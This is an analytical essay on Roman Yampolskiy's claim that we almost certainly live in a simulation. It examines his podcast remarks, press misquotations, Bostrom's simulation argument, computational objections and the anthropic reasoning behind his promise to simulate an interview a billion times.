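# Roman Yampolskiy's claim that we are almost certainly living in a simulation

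## What Yampolskiy said and how it was reported

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that a computer program, run by someone or something outside it, produces us and the world we see. Its proponents mean this literally. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Nick Bostrom*, the philosopher who gave the idea its modern form describes an advanced civilisation that built a great many computers, one of which generates our surroundings, our brains, and everything we think and feel. Writers on the subject call whoever runs the program the simulators and call the unsimulated world base reality. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argues only that at least one of three propositions is true, one of which is the simulation hypothesis. People who accept the hypothesis vary in how confident they are, and philosophers call the probability a person gives to a claim that person's credence in it.

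Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is about as confident as anyone that we are living in a simulation. He works on AI safety and is best known for arguing that nobody could keep control of a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. In a September podcast interview (The Great Simplification, 2026), he called for a permanent ban on building one.

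### The exchange with Steven Bartlett

The remark that made the news comes from The Diary of a CEO, British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett's podcast. The episode, The Diary Of CEO's *Roman Yampolskiy* (2025), was released on 4 September and runs for an hour and a half, much of it about jobs and human extinction. Simulation comes up about 56 minutes in. Sozai's *The AI Safety Expert* is a machine-made transcript of the episode that does not label the two speakers and may contain small errors.

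Bartlett raised the subject. Google had recently shown a tool that turns a picture or a short prompt into a three-dimensional world, and he was struck that changes to the world persist. If you paint a wall, turn away and look back, the paint is still there. He thought this looked like an early step toward a simulation he could not tell apart from his own surroundings. "That's why I think we are in one," Yampolskiy answered. He said AI was getting close to human-level agents, and virtual reality was getting close to being indistinguishable from our own. When Bartlett asked him for first principles, he promised to run a billion simulations of the interview as soon as that became cheap. He added that superintelligent systems would routinely simulate whole planets as part of thinking through a problem.

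Yampolskiy expressed different degrees of confidence within a few minutes. He began with "pretty sure". When Bartlett summed up his view as "probably a simulation", he replied "Most likely". Bartlett then asked for a percentage, and Yampolskiy answered "Very close to certainty", the phrase that spread. He never gave a figure for his own belief. The "one in a billion" in the conversation is the chance of being in the original interview if somebody runs a billion copies of it, and it is easy to mistake for his credence.

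He also argued that every religion describes a superintelligent being who creates a fake world, perhaps as a test. He suggested that if you explained the simulation hypothesis to an isolated tribe in its own language and came back two generations later, you would find a religion. This is thin evidence. Theravada Buddhism and Jainism have no creator god, and believers who do have one mostly think the world God made is real. Yampolskiy had already heard that second objection from the podcaster Joe Rogan in July 2025, two months before he told Bartlett that religions describe a fake world. In Speak's *#2345*, a rough machine transcript of the Rogan interview, Rogan points out that religious people "don't think it's a fake world", and Yampolskiy falls back on "Made world". That is a much weaker point of agreement, since any theist accepts that the world was made without supposing that it runs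 on a computer.

When asked what lies outside the simulation, Yampolskiy said he did not know, but he thought one could infer some of the simulators' properties from their work. He considered them brilliant engineers, scientists and artists, but "not so good with morals and ethics." Bartlett defended them by saying that pain teaches people to keep their hands out of the fire. Yampolskiy answered that mild discomfort would teach the same lesson and that nobody needs to feel what it is like to burn alive. He had made the same point to Rogan, saying that a pain scale could stop at 100 because anything above that teaches nothing more. Rogan thought that real progress takes extreme motives, and Yampolskiy replied, "It seems that simulators agree with you."

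This argument is the problem of evil with an engineer in the place of God. It assumes the simulation hypothesis and doesn't support it. It also assumes that the simulators know about the suffering, but Yampolskiy had told Rogan that the simulation might be running unobserved, as one of a billion random experiments that some child started. In that case, the fault would be neglect.

Yampolskiy told Bartlett that the belief changes very little in his life. "Pain still hurts," love is still love, and the "little 1% difference" is that he wants to know what is outside and writes papers about it. Bartlett had noticed that people seem to lose some sense of meaning when he brings up the idea. Yampolskiy replied by asking whether religious people, who also believe in another world that matters more than this one, value their lives any less. His position is at least consistent with his work on AI safety,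 because if simulated suffering is real suffering, as he had insisted to Rogan, then an AI that kills everyone inside a simulation is still a catastrophe for them.

### Earlier and later interviews

Yampolskiy had already made this claim before September 2025. In *Roman Yampolskiy*, a June 2024 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked him for the probability that we live in a simulation. He replied, "I know never to say 100%, but pretty close to that," and then turned to his paper about escaping from one. Shortly before the question, he had wondered how we come to exist in exactly the most interesting twenty or thirty years out of some fifteen billion.

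In the Rogan interview, Yampolskiy said more about who the simulators might be and what they might want. His preferred guess, which he defended as the simplest, was "future us running ancestral simulations", but he also allowed for aliens, and for alien dolphins dreaming. The motives he suggested were entertainment, science, market research into which coffee sells best, and a safety exercise to find out how a civilisation can do AI research without creating a dangerous superintelligence. He is much less committed to these details than to the main claim. That is reasonable in principle, because an argument from the sheer number of simulations might work whoever runs them, but it means his case depends almost entirely on that number.

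Yampolskiy was still discussing the subject in 2026. *We're Simulated. AI Is Conscious. And We Can't Win*, his two-hour Theories of Everything interview with the podcaster Curt Jaimungal, appeared on 1 June. In the accompanying newsletter post of the same title, Jaimungal refers to the simulation Yampolskiy thinks we are "probably living inside". "Probably" is much weaker than "very close to certainty", but it is Jaimungal's word, in a summary written to attract listeners, so it is poor evidence that Yampolskiy had become less confident.

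### What the coverage got wrong

The Diary Of A CEO was the first to overstate the claim, putting "Proof We're Living In a Simulation!" in the episode's title although Yampolskiy offered no proof. He told Bartlett that if you believe we can create human-level AI and virtual reality as good as this world, it follows that you are probably in a simulation. He had been more explicit about the lack of proof in July, when he told Rogan that the idea of earlier civilisations setting up local simulations made sense as a theory, "but I cannot experimentally prove it to you."

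Five days after the episode, Fortune (2025) led its coverage with jobs and the 60 to 80 hours a week that people would have free once they lost them. The British entertainment site LADbible covered the simulation claim in *AI expert reveals why he's 'almost certain' we're living in a simulation*. Yampolskiy's words were "very close to certainty", but the misquotation is minor, and the article gives the right phrase further down. Its errors about the reasoning matter more. The article says that Bostrom argued three propositions and leaves out that he claims only that at least one of them is true. A reader would think Bostrom was asserting all three, when the first two describe ways the third could be false. The article then reports that Yampolskiy believes in the simulation "for this exact reason", meaning the third proposition. Yampolskiy did say "that's exactly the reason", but he was talking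 about AI agents and virtual reality.

The same article also shortens Yampolskiy's promise to run billions of simulations. It omits the end of the sentence, which in Sozai's transcript reads "making sure you are statistically in one". Those words connect the promise to his claim that we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

LADbible covered the interview again seven months later. In *AI expert explains why he is 'very close to certainty'*, published on 7 April, Seddon (2026) writes that Yampolskiy joined Bartlett "last week". But everything in the article matches the September 2025 recording, including the Google tool (which Seddon identifies as Genie 3), the children with ten video games each, and the running time of close to 90 minutes. The show did re-release part of the conversation, as The Diary Of CEO's *Most Replayed Moment* (2026), but that 37-minute extract is about jobs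 and came out on 22 May, more than six weeks after Seddon's article. "Last week" is most likely a mistake, perhaps by a writer who came across an old clip that was circulating again.

Seddon also quotes Yampolskiy as saying that AI is close to creating "human agents, human revelations". The transcript has "human level agents", which sounds nearly the same when spoken fast, so a person or a piece of software misheard it. The error removes one of the two technologies that Yampolskiy's argument relies on. Seddon's paraphrase misrepresents him more seriously. It has Yampolskiy believing that humankind is "so entrenched in technological lives that we're essentially living in a simulation". Yampolskiy's claim is that the table in front of him is the output of a program, not that people spend too much time using technology.

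Both articles also omitted an assumption that the argument depends on. Yampolskiy told Bartlett he was assuming that AI can have experiences of its own, and he set the matter aside as a separate philosophical question. If the people inside a simulation would feel nothing, anyone who does feel something has good reason to think they are not one of them.

### How many people agree with him

"There is a lot of agreement on that," Yampolskiy told Bartlett, right after calling the simulation most likely. In the transcript, his remarks on religion follow immediately, so he may have meant agreement among religions. A little later he said, more carefully, that more and more people today give the hypothesis a "non-trivial probability", and "A few people as high as I am".

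Elon Musk is the obvious example of someone as confident as Yampolskiy. He has put the chance that we are in base reality at one in billions, and Rogan brought up a similar remark in the July interview. Other published estimates are much lower. The philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote a book about simulated worlds and takes the hypothesis seriously, puts the probability that we are in a simulation at roughly 25%. The astronomer David Kipping calculated in a 2020 paper that it is below 50%. Bostrom now declines to give a number, although Yampolskiy's paper on escaping the simulation lists him at 20 to 50%.

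The gap between these people is wider than the percentages suggest. If "very close to certainty" means 99%, which is probably too low, Yampolskiy's odds are 99 to 1 in favour, while Chalmers's 25% is odds of 3 to 1 against. To move from Chalmers's view to Yampolskiy's, a person would need evidence about 300 times likelier in a simulated world than in base reality. A few well-known people are not a representative sample, and those who publish a credence in the simulation hypothesis presumably find it more interesting than most people do. Still, those who have thought about it hardest usually consider it a real possibility but no more than 50% likely. Yampolskiy can fairly cite them to show that the hypothesis deserves attention, but not to support near-certainty.

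Few people have responded to Yampolskiy directly. Critics of the hypothesis usually target Bostrom or Silicon Valley. For example, the full headline of The Skeptic's *Our universe is not just a computer simulation* (October 2026) also names "the billionaires of Big Tech". Most of the direct responses come from his interviewers. Jaimungal says he told Yampolskiy "I agree with his spirit but disagree with his text", but doesn't link the disagreement to any particular subject they discussed.

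Rogan argued that if people are one day going to invent perfect simulations, there has to be a time before the invention, and we can trace the technology's progress from MS-DOS to the present. "Why wouldn't I assume that moment is now?" he asked. Yampolskiy granted that this was possible but thought it much less likely, statistically. He said Rogan was looking at thirty years and should look at fifteen billion, in which the same process could have run its course billions of times. He added that a simulation of those thirty years would look the same from inside, with the technology starting somewhere and improving. Rogan was not persuaded, and Yampolskiy did not seem surprised. He said half the people who hear the argument think it is "the dumbest argument in the world" and the other half think it is brilliant.

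## The argument from AI and virtual reality

In conversation, Yampolskiy gives his main argument in pieces. Put in order, what he told Bartlett comes to this:

1. People will build AI agents at human level.
2. Virtual reality will become indistinguishable from the world around us.
3. Once both are cheap, people will run simulations in huge numbers for research and games, and superintelligences will run more as part of their thinking.
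4. Simulated worlds will therefore far outnumber the real one.
5. So we are almost certainly in a simulated world.

In this argument, virtual reality provides the surroundings and AI provides the inhabitants. Better headsets alone would never produce anyone who exists only inside a program, because a person wearing one still has a brain in the outside world. The last step also needs a rule for turning a count of worlds into a probability that ours is simulated. Yampolskiy leaves this rule implicit, while Bostrom states it in a similar argument.

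### Bostrom's three propositions

In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, a draft of the paper he published two years later, Bostrom (2001) considers the abilities of a "posthuman" civilisation, one with most of the technology that physics allows. He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. He estimates that an ancestor-simulation, his term for a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind, would take 10³² to 10³⁵ operations. Even at the top of that range, the computer would need only a ten-millionth of a second.

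Let p be the share of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, f the share of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If each simulation holds about as many people as the real history did, then

simulated fraction of people = (p × f × N) / (p × f × N + 1)

The 1 stands for the single unsimulated history that every civilisation has. Suppose that only one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, that only one in a hundred of those is interested, and that each interested one runs a million simulations. Then p × f × N is 100, and 100 out of every 101 people are in a simulation. N could be far larger than a million, so the fraction stays close to 1 unless p or f is minute. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these propositions is true:

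- Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they become posthuman.
- Almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The indifference principle turns the fraction into a credence by requiring someone who cannot tell which of several observers they are to give each the same probability. If 99% of the people with experiences like yours are in simulations, and you can't tell whether you are one of them, you should be 99% confident that you are. This also answers Rogan's question about why we shouldn't assume that we live just before the invention, a point on which he had pressed Bostrom in 2019. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) replies that if everyone who can't tell guesses that they are in an early generation, almost everyone guesses wrong.

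None of this makes the simulation hypothesis nearly certain. Yampolskiy reaches near-certainty by rejecting the other two propositions. He thinks the technology is close, so he doesn't expect civilisations to die out before they can run simulations. He also thinks the demand for simulations is obvious, so he doesn't expect civilisations to abstain from running them. To be 99% sure that we are in a simulation, he can give extinction and abstention a combined probability of only about 1%.

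Bostrom sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three propositions. In the 2001 draft he suggested dividing one's doubt roughly evenly among them, which would give the simulation hypothesis about a third. In the FAQ he notes that people who accept his argument often find it obvious which proposition is true, but they pick different ones. "Many if not all of these people are overconfident," he writes. This judgement doesn't refute Yampolskiy, but it shows that he needs evidence for favouring the simulation hypothesis over the other two. Progress in AI is some evidence that p is not tiny, but it is much weaker evidence about f, because what people today would like to do with cheap computing is a poor guide to what a civilisation thousands of years ahead of them would want. Bostrom's draft raises the possibility that posthumans will find many of our desires silly.

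### Counting programs and counting people

Yampolskiy told Bartlett that a billion children with ten video games each makes "10 billion simulations". But Bostrom's fraction is a fraction of people, not programs, so if nobody inside today's games feels anything, those games add nothing to it.

A future game full of conscious dragons would not support the argument much either. The indifference principle covers observers who can't tell which of them they are, and we can tell that we are not dragons. Bostrom says in the FAQ that he concentrated on ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid there, and that it is less clear whether the principle extends to observers with very different experiences. The virtual reality therefore has to resemble our world for the existence of people inside it to bear on whether we are simulated. Convincing them that their world is real might take much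 less, since someone who has only ever known a simulated world has nothing to compare it with.

The argument therefore needs conscious simulated humans. Bostrom assumes substrate-independence, the thesis that a mind can run on silicon as well as on nerve cells. He needs only the weaker claim that reproducing the computational processes of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps neuron by neuron, would produce experience. He says explicitly that he need not assume a machine would have experience merely because it behaves like a human.

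Yampolskiy starts from AI agents, which engineers do not build by copying a brain. If the inhabitants of his simulations are descendants of today's agents, he needs the stronger assumption that Bostrom was careful to avoid. He could switch to copied brains instead, but then progress in AI agents would no longer show that the technology is nearly here.

The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doubts that even the copied brain would have experiences like ours. Brains have large-scale electrical oscillations as well as firing neurons, and he suspects that experience depends on how the two affect each other, including their exact timing. A computer can store numbers that represent an oscillation without anything in it oscillating in the right way. A common argument for the opposite view is that someone's neurons could be replaced with artificial ones, one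 at a time, without the person noticing any change. Godfrey-Smith answers that real replacements would slightly alter the timing and the behaviour at each step, so experience might not survive to the end. He admits that he can't show substrate-independence to be false, but he argues that the usual reasons for believing it are bad.

This matters even to people who don't side with Godfrey-Smith. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that software can't feel anything can be at most about 90% confident of being software. Near-certainty about the simulation hypothesis therefore requires near-certainty that programs can be conscious, which Yampolskiy set aside as a separate question.

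### The cost of computing a world

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that computation uses. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Vazza (2025) considered three cases and calculated the least energy that a simulation of our world would need in each. He relied on the holographic principle, by which a region's surface area limits the information inside it, and on the least heat that a computer can give off when it erases one bit.

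| What the program simulates | Smallest detail | Information | Energy to encode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ erg |
| Earth in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | about 3 × 10⁵⁹ erg |
| Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10³⁵ erg |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ergs, and a full copy of it would take about 10³⁰ times that much energy. Storing the Earth in full detail would require converting all the stars of a typical globular cluster into energy, and every time step would require roughly the same amount again.

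The low-resolution Earth is cheap to store, since the Sun radiates that much energy in two minutes. Running it is the hard part. Vazza took the resolution from neutrinos, particles that fly straight through the planet and that detectors occasionally catch. The most energetic one recorded has a wavelength of about 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm, so he had the program track the whole planet at that scale, in steps of 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even with a black hole as the computer, which is the fastest arrangement known to physics, one simulated second would take between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (Vazza prints 14 million for the lower figure, but his own number of seconds comes to 1.3 million.)

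Bostrom replies that Vazza has missed the point, because the simulation needs only enough detail to look real to the people inside it. A program can leave out the interior of the Earth, simulate distant galaxies only roughly, and fill in microscopic detail when someone looks through a microscope. If someone notices a mistake, the simulators can edit that person's memory or go back to a saved point and run the scene again. Bostrom had made most of these suggestions in 2001, when he called simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible".

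Edge and Brown (2026) sided with Bostrom in a commentary that reuses Vazza's title. In their companion essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they complain that Vazza devoted just one paragraph to simulations of experience alone and merely asserted that keeping many people's experiences consistent would soon require as many resources as simulating a planet. Vazza (2026) replied on the social network Mastodon that he stood by his result. He wrote that he had tested the versions that physics can test and couldn't see how to test a "solipsistic" one.

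Bostrom's argument is the stronger one here. Vazza allows in a footnote that the simulator could feed fake data to astrophysicists and cosmologists to keep them busy. Such a simulator could presumably also fake a neutrino detector's readings without simulating neutrinos in every cubic centimetre of rock. And even if Bostrom's highest estimate of the computation needed for an ancestor-simulation were a trillion times too low, his planet-sized computer would still finish one in about 28 hours. Vazza's calculation does rule out what many people imagine when they hear the claim, which is a machine in a universe like ours computing every particle of this one.

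Still, the reply makes the simulation hypothesis harder to test. The simulators have to keep billions of people's observations consistent with one another and with every instrument and written record, and no one has calculated how much computing power that would take. Bostrom assumes that superintelligent software would do this by inventing details as they are needed. This may well be possible, but Bostrom can always assume that the software is capable enough to keep any experiment a physicist proposes from exposing the simulation.

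### Is our world computable?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues raise a separate objection in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025). They argue that no algorithm could produce our universe, however much computing power it had. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system, a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They conclude that some physical truths lie beyond any algorithm, and that the universe therefore can't be a simulation, because a simulation is an algorithm.

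Faizal and colleagues' conclusion doesn't follow, because proving things about a process is different from running it, as Redden (2025) points out in *Provability vs. Execution*. He uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down, but any laptop can run the game because computing the next step doesn't require knowing that. A commenter in the forum thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) raises the same counterexample. Redden wrote his comment as a personal project and has none of Krauss's standing, but his point is elementary and correct. For their argument to work, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that nature solves problems no computer can solve in order to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has found a process that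 does.

They also rely on an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can grasp truths that no algorithm can reach. If it were sound, it would be a serious problem for the idea that people can be simulated, but few logicians accept it. Even if the universe had an uncomputable foundation, Bostrom's version would be unaffected, because it doesn't require the simulators to reproduce that foundation.

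Computer science has also produced a result that seems to favour the simulation hypothesis. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a universe could contain a computer that simulates the entire universe, including the computer itself, if a computer can calculate how the universe evolves and the universe can run any program. The simulated computer would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end, but Wolpert shows that this creates no contradiction. He doesn't claim that our universe meets the two conditions. He also proves that no general procedure could sort the universes that can simulate themselves from those that can't.

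A simulation within a simulation is logically possible, but we can't infer from this how likely one is. Wolpert doubts that the probability even makes sense. Probability can't be spread evenly over an infinite list of universes, and no experiment could check anyone's estimate. This is a problem for Chalmers's 25% as well as for Yampolskiy's near-certainty. It is worst when the simulators might live in another universe, and milder when they are supposed to be our own descendants, because the counting is then within a single history.

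### Evidence from inside a simulation

Yampolskiy's evidence is the progress of AI, the quality of virtual reality, and the number of children who play games. If he is right, all of this is the output of a program. The simulators could have given their program any physics and any technology, so it is unclear why its output would be evidence of what computers can do in base reality.

Bostrom answers in the FAQ by considering the two possibilities separately. If we are in a simulation, his third proposition is true. If we are not, our evidence is genuine and shows that advanced civilisations could run vast numbers of simulations, so the original argument holds. Either way, at least one of the three propositions is true.

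This works as a defence of Bostrom's claim but gives less support to Yampolskiy, who needs the third proposition in particular. In the case where our evidence is genuine, we are by assumption not in a simulation, so the argument establishes extinction or abstention. It does not assign probabilities to the two cases.

Some philosophers instead ask which possible worlds contain someone having exactly your experiences, and how plausible each world was before you considered any evidence. In some of these worlds, you live in a base reality whose people are about to build simulations. Others have the same overall structure, but you live inside one of the simulations. If you find the first kind believable, it is hard to justify giving the second a probability near zero. This version of the argument doesn't assume that physics inside a simulation matches physics outside it. But it depends on judgements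 of prior plausibility, which vary widely between people, and it can't get from the number of video games to a probability near 100%.

The worry also limits how Yampolskiy can answer Vazza, who concedes that simulators in a universe with different physical constants might easily simulate a low-resolution Earth. If Yampolskiy replies that base reality is such a universe, our own technology is no longer a guide to what the simulators have, and he loses his reason for thinking that they run billions of simulations. Godfrey-Smith similarly argues that anyone who seriously suspects that their memories and background knowledge are part of a program has lost the basis for guessing what the programmers want.

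### Superintelligent simulators and human extinction

Yampolskiy expects both people and superintelligences to run simulations, but another of his forecasts makes the superintelligences far more important to his argument. He told Fridman in 2024 that there is a 99.9% chance of AI causing human extinction within a hundred years. If that happens, people will not have long to run simulations. When he spoke to Rogan, he preferred the explanation that a "future us" runs ancestral simulations, but after extinction there would be no "future us" to run them.

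On its face, the forecast supports the first of Bostrom's propositions, that civilisations like ours die out before reaching technological maturity. Bostrom discusses nearly the same case in the FAQ. He writes that if we discovered hazards that destroy practically every civilisation on the way to maturity, we should raise our credence in early extinction and lower it in the simulation hypothesis.

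Yampolskiy could try to answer with arithmetic, but he would have to treat his 99.9% as the share of civilisations that die, when it is his confidence in a prediction. The arithmetic would assume that one civilisation in a thousand survives, that one survivor in a hundred is interested in simulations, and that each of those runs a billion. Then p × f × N is 10,000, and 99.99% of people are still in simulations. But he makes the prediction because he thinks nobody can keep control of a superintelligence. If that is true here, it is presumably true everywhere, and then nearly every civilisation that builds one is lost. The remaining 0.1% is mostly the chance that he is wrong, rather than the share of civilisations that survive.

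A better answer on his behalf is that the AI would survive human extinction and could run the simulations itself. Bostrom's counting argument works just as well if the simulators are machines, although he describes the posthuman stage as something that humankind reaches. A superintelligence that had killed everyone would have a planet's worth of material for computers, and Yampolskiy already expects such systems to simulate whole planets while they think. The argument then depends on whether an AI would choose to simulate people like us.

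An AI might want to simulate our time because we would be the nearest thing it had to ancestors, and the years in which people built AI would be the part of history that best explained its origin. That would fit Yampolskiy's surprise at living in what he considers the most interesting few decades out of fifteen billion years. An AI that expected to meet others of its kind might also run simulations to learn what sort of civilisations produce them.

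There are good reasons, though, to doubt that advanced AIs would run many simulations containing conscious beings. Bostrom's draft suggests that ancestor-simulations may have negligible scientific value for a mind so far beyond ours. Godfrey-Smith asks what anyone, including some distant version of ChatGPT, would gain from running them in large numbers, and why a research project would need a whole world when a small part would do. For example, a system working out how to protect a city from floods has to predict the water and the traffic, but it doesn't have to simulate every resident's childhood. Simulations that an AI runs as part of its thinking would probably be short and rough, and most would contain no conscious beings.

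Self-preservation might also deter it. Harris argues in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that a civilisation which can't rule out being in a simulation takes a risk when it creates conscious simulated people. Those people may build simulations of their own, whose inhabitants may do the same, until the load exceeds what the computers in base reality can carry. Or someone closer to base reality may foresee this and shut the whole branch down. Harris concludes that advanced civilisations probably abstain, which is Bostrom's second proposition.

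In general, this argument is weaker than Harris thinks, because a handful of reckless civilisations could run enough simulations to outnumber everyone else, and simulators could reduce the danger by ending each run before its inhabitants built computers of their own. The argument is somewhat stronger when the simulator is a superintelligence that values its own survival. According to Bostrom's draft, abstention could become nearly universal if almost all posthumans lost the desire to run ancestor-simulations, or if they came to see them as wrong and had a social order able to enforce a ban. Both routes depend on a great many individuals, whereas a single AI in charge could settle the matter with one decision. Abstention is therefore more plausible in the future that Yampolskiy predicts than in one full of independent people with their own computers. We also can't count on a superintelligence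 that nobody can control to fill billions of worlds with conscious human beings.

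## The promise to simulate the interview a billion times

The argument from AI and virtual reality depends on other people, or machines, choosing to run simulations. Yampolskiy promised to run a billion simulations of the interview himself once they cost about $10 a month. That would leave Bartlett a "one in a billion" chance of being in the real one. Yampolskiy called this "retroactive placement", meaning that a commitment to simulate this moment later makes it likely that Bartlett is in a simulation now. The promise seems to refute Bostrom's second proposition, that almost nobody runs such simulations, because Yampolskiy says he will run them.

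### Where the idea comes from

The idea appears in a short passage of *Hacking the Simulation* (2022), Yampolskiy's paper on escaping from a simulation. The paper says that once the technology is cheap, people could raise the probability that we are simulated by running many simulations of "our current year", and that committing now to run enough of them can raise that probability until it "asymptotically approaches 100%". Yampolskiy gives no derivation. He cites Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension and the far future, for the uncertainty that copies create. He cites Paul Almond's 2010 article "Can you retroactively put yourself in a computer simulation?" for the effect of committing in advance. The article's title is close to the phrase Yampolskiy used with Bartlett.

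Turchin explains in *Back to the Future* that indexical uncertainty is the position of someone who doesn't know which of several copies he is. If someone makes 100 copies of you and puts each in a box, with 99 boxes red on the outside and one green, you should be 99% confident that your box is red. Whoever makes the copies can therefore change where you should expect to find yourself.

Turchin wants to use this to rescue people from suffering, including people who died long ago. A benevolent superintelligence would make a thousand copies of a sufferer's next moment, with the pain gone, and the sufferer could then expect relief with a probability of about 99.9%. But Turchin thinks someone who allows for doubts about the philosophy would give the rescue only a 10 to 50% chance of working. The 10 to 50% estimate doesn't apply directly to Yampolskiy's promise, because the rescue needs assumptions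 that the promise does not, such as that every possible universe exists. Both assume that a digital copy of a person counts as much as the biological original.

### How much a promise is worth

In Turchin's example the hundred copies already exist, but Bartlett has only a promise that copies of him will be made. Let N be the number of copies promised, and let q be his credence that someone in base reality will make them and that they will be conscious and unable to tell themselves from the original. The chance that he is a copy depends on which of two rules he uses.

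The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were picked at random from the observers that actually exist. A world is not made likelier by holding more of them, so the probability that the copies get made stays at q. If they do, Bartlett is one of N + 1 people in his situation, and

chance of being a copy = qN / (N + 1)

The probability that Bartlett is a simulated copy can never exceed q, the probability that the promise produces the copies. If the promise has a 10% chance of producing a billion copies, Bartlett should be about 10% confident that he is one. Promising a trillion copies instead would make no difference.

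The self-indication assumption gives more weight to possible worlds in proportion to how many observers in your situation they hold. The world with copies gets a weight of q for each of its N + 1 Bartletts, and the world without them gets 1 − q for its only one. The copies then have a total weight of qN, and the two possible originals have a total weight of 1, so

chance of being a copy = qN / (qN + 1)

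With the same 10% and the same billion copies, the answer is now about 99.999999%.

| Credence that a billion copies get made | Chance of being a copy (self-sampling) | Chance of being a copy (self-indication) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9999998% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.999999% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 99.9% |
| One in a billion | 0.0000001% | 50% |

The last row shows why many philosophers distrust the self-indication assumption. Under this assumption, Bartlett has an even chance of being simulated although the promise will almost certainly fail. Bostrom's best-known example against the assumption is a "presumptuous philosopher", who tells physicists not to bother with an experiment to decide between two theories, because one of them implies a trillion times as many observers and is therefore almost certainly true. Yampolskiy's promise produces a similar result. If someone is 90%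 sure that no program can feel anything, but has no other doubts about the promise, their q is 10%. The self-indication assumption then makes them almost certain that programs can feel, although nobody has examined a program.

The self-sampling assumption has an equally strange consequence. Suppose Bartlett learned that he was in the original interview. You would not expect this to affect his estimate of whether Yampolskiy will keep a promise decades later, and under the self-indication assumption he would give the promise its original 10% chance. Under the self-sampling assumption he would give it about one chance in nine billion, because a person picked at random from a world with a billion copies would hardly ever be the original. This resembles the doomsday argument, which treats our early place in human history as evidence that few people will come after us. Philosophers also object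 that the assumption requires a reference class, the set of observers you imagine being picked from, and that they have no agreed way to choose one.

Yampolskiy's best support here is an argument by the philosopher Teruji Thomas. As Riley Harris explains in *Summary*, Thomas asks how many simulated people we should expect for each unsimulated person in worlds like ours, assuming we are not simulated. He proves that the odds that we are in a simulation are at least this expected ratio, provided that living in such a world is almost all the relevant evidence we have. A 10% chance of a billion copies gives an expected ratio of 100 million to one. Yampolskiy would then need to show only that his chance of keeping his promise isn't minute, not that he probably will.

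A defender of the self-sampling assumption would reject the starting point. On that view, someone who supposes that he is the original should also suppose that the copies almost certainly never get made, and the expected ratio drops to about one to nine. So the disagreement is about how likely the promise is to succeed if this is the original interview. An ordinary estimate of that likelihood leads to near-certainty that this interview isn't the original. That result is uncomfortable for Yampolskiy's critics, but it rests on a disputed way of reasoning, which he gave Bartlett no argument for.

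The two assumptions can agree if there are many original interviews. Bostrom points out in his FAQ that the universe may be so large that every possible human observation is made by someone somewhere. In that case many original Bartletts hear the promise. If a tenth of the original Yampolskiys keep it, copies outnumber originals by about 100 million to one, and even the self-sampling assumption gives Bartlett a 99.999999% chance of being simulated. This works for questions whose answers vary from place to place, such as whether Yampolskiy runs out of money. Whether a program can be conscious presumably has the same answer everywhere, so doubt about that would still limit Bartlett's confidence under the self-sampling assumption.

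### The interview comes before its copies

One objection is that nobody could simulate the interview in September 2025, so Bartlett could not have been a copy. Bostrom's reply about early generations applies here too, since every copy would also see a 2025 date on his phone.

That is a good answer about timing, but it doesn't help estimate q, because it assumes that simulated people with experiences like ours will eventually far outnumber unsimulated ones. We don't know whether Yampolskiy's copies will ever exist.

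The promise also has a timing problem. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin et al., 2019), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, predicts that the owners of a simulation will end it as soon as it has served its purpose. If a simulation of the interview stops when the interview does, then a Bartlett who is driving home afterwards is not in one of the promised copies. He might still be in some other simulation, but "one in a billion" no longer describes his odds of being in the real world.

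Seeing Yampolskiy keep his promise might even be evidence that you are not in a simulation. Harris notes that most simulations probably contain no simulations of their own, so finding a laboratory that really was running billions of them could make it less likely that you were in one. If the laboratory only appeared to be running them, it is unclear whether that would make it more or less likely.

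### Cause and evidence

Yampolskiy's promise can't put Bartlett in a simulation, though it sounded that way when he said he was "making sure" that Bartlett was statistically in one. If Bartlett was in base reality in 2025, nothing Yampolskiy does with a computer in 2045 will change that. The promise can at most be evidence about where Bartlett already was.

Posting as PaulAlmond on the forum LessWrong, Almond suggests that when you "choose" to pick up a glass, you are finding out that you were predisposed to pick it up. His example is based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills boxes with money according to what it expects you to choose. The subject sits at a desk with two buttons, one for opening a single box and one for opening both. Just before the subject presses one, a computer reads the decision forming in the subject's brain and sets the amounts in the boxes. Pressing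 a button doesn't change the amounts, but the subject learns something from it about what the computer has already put there.

By the same reasoning, if Yampolskiy sincerely commits to simulating the interview, he learns that he is the sort of person who runs such simulations. If he is a copy, the original Yampolskiy was presumably the same sort of person. His commitment therefore gives him some evidence that the copies exist, even though it doesn't affect the past.

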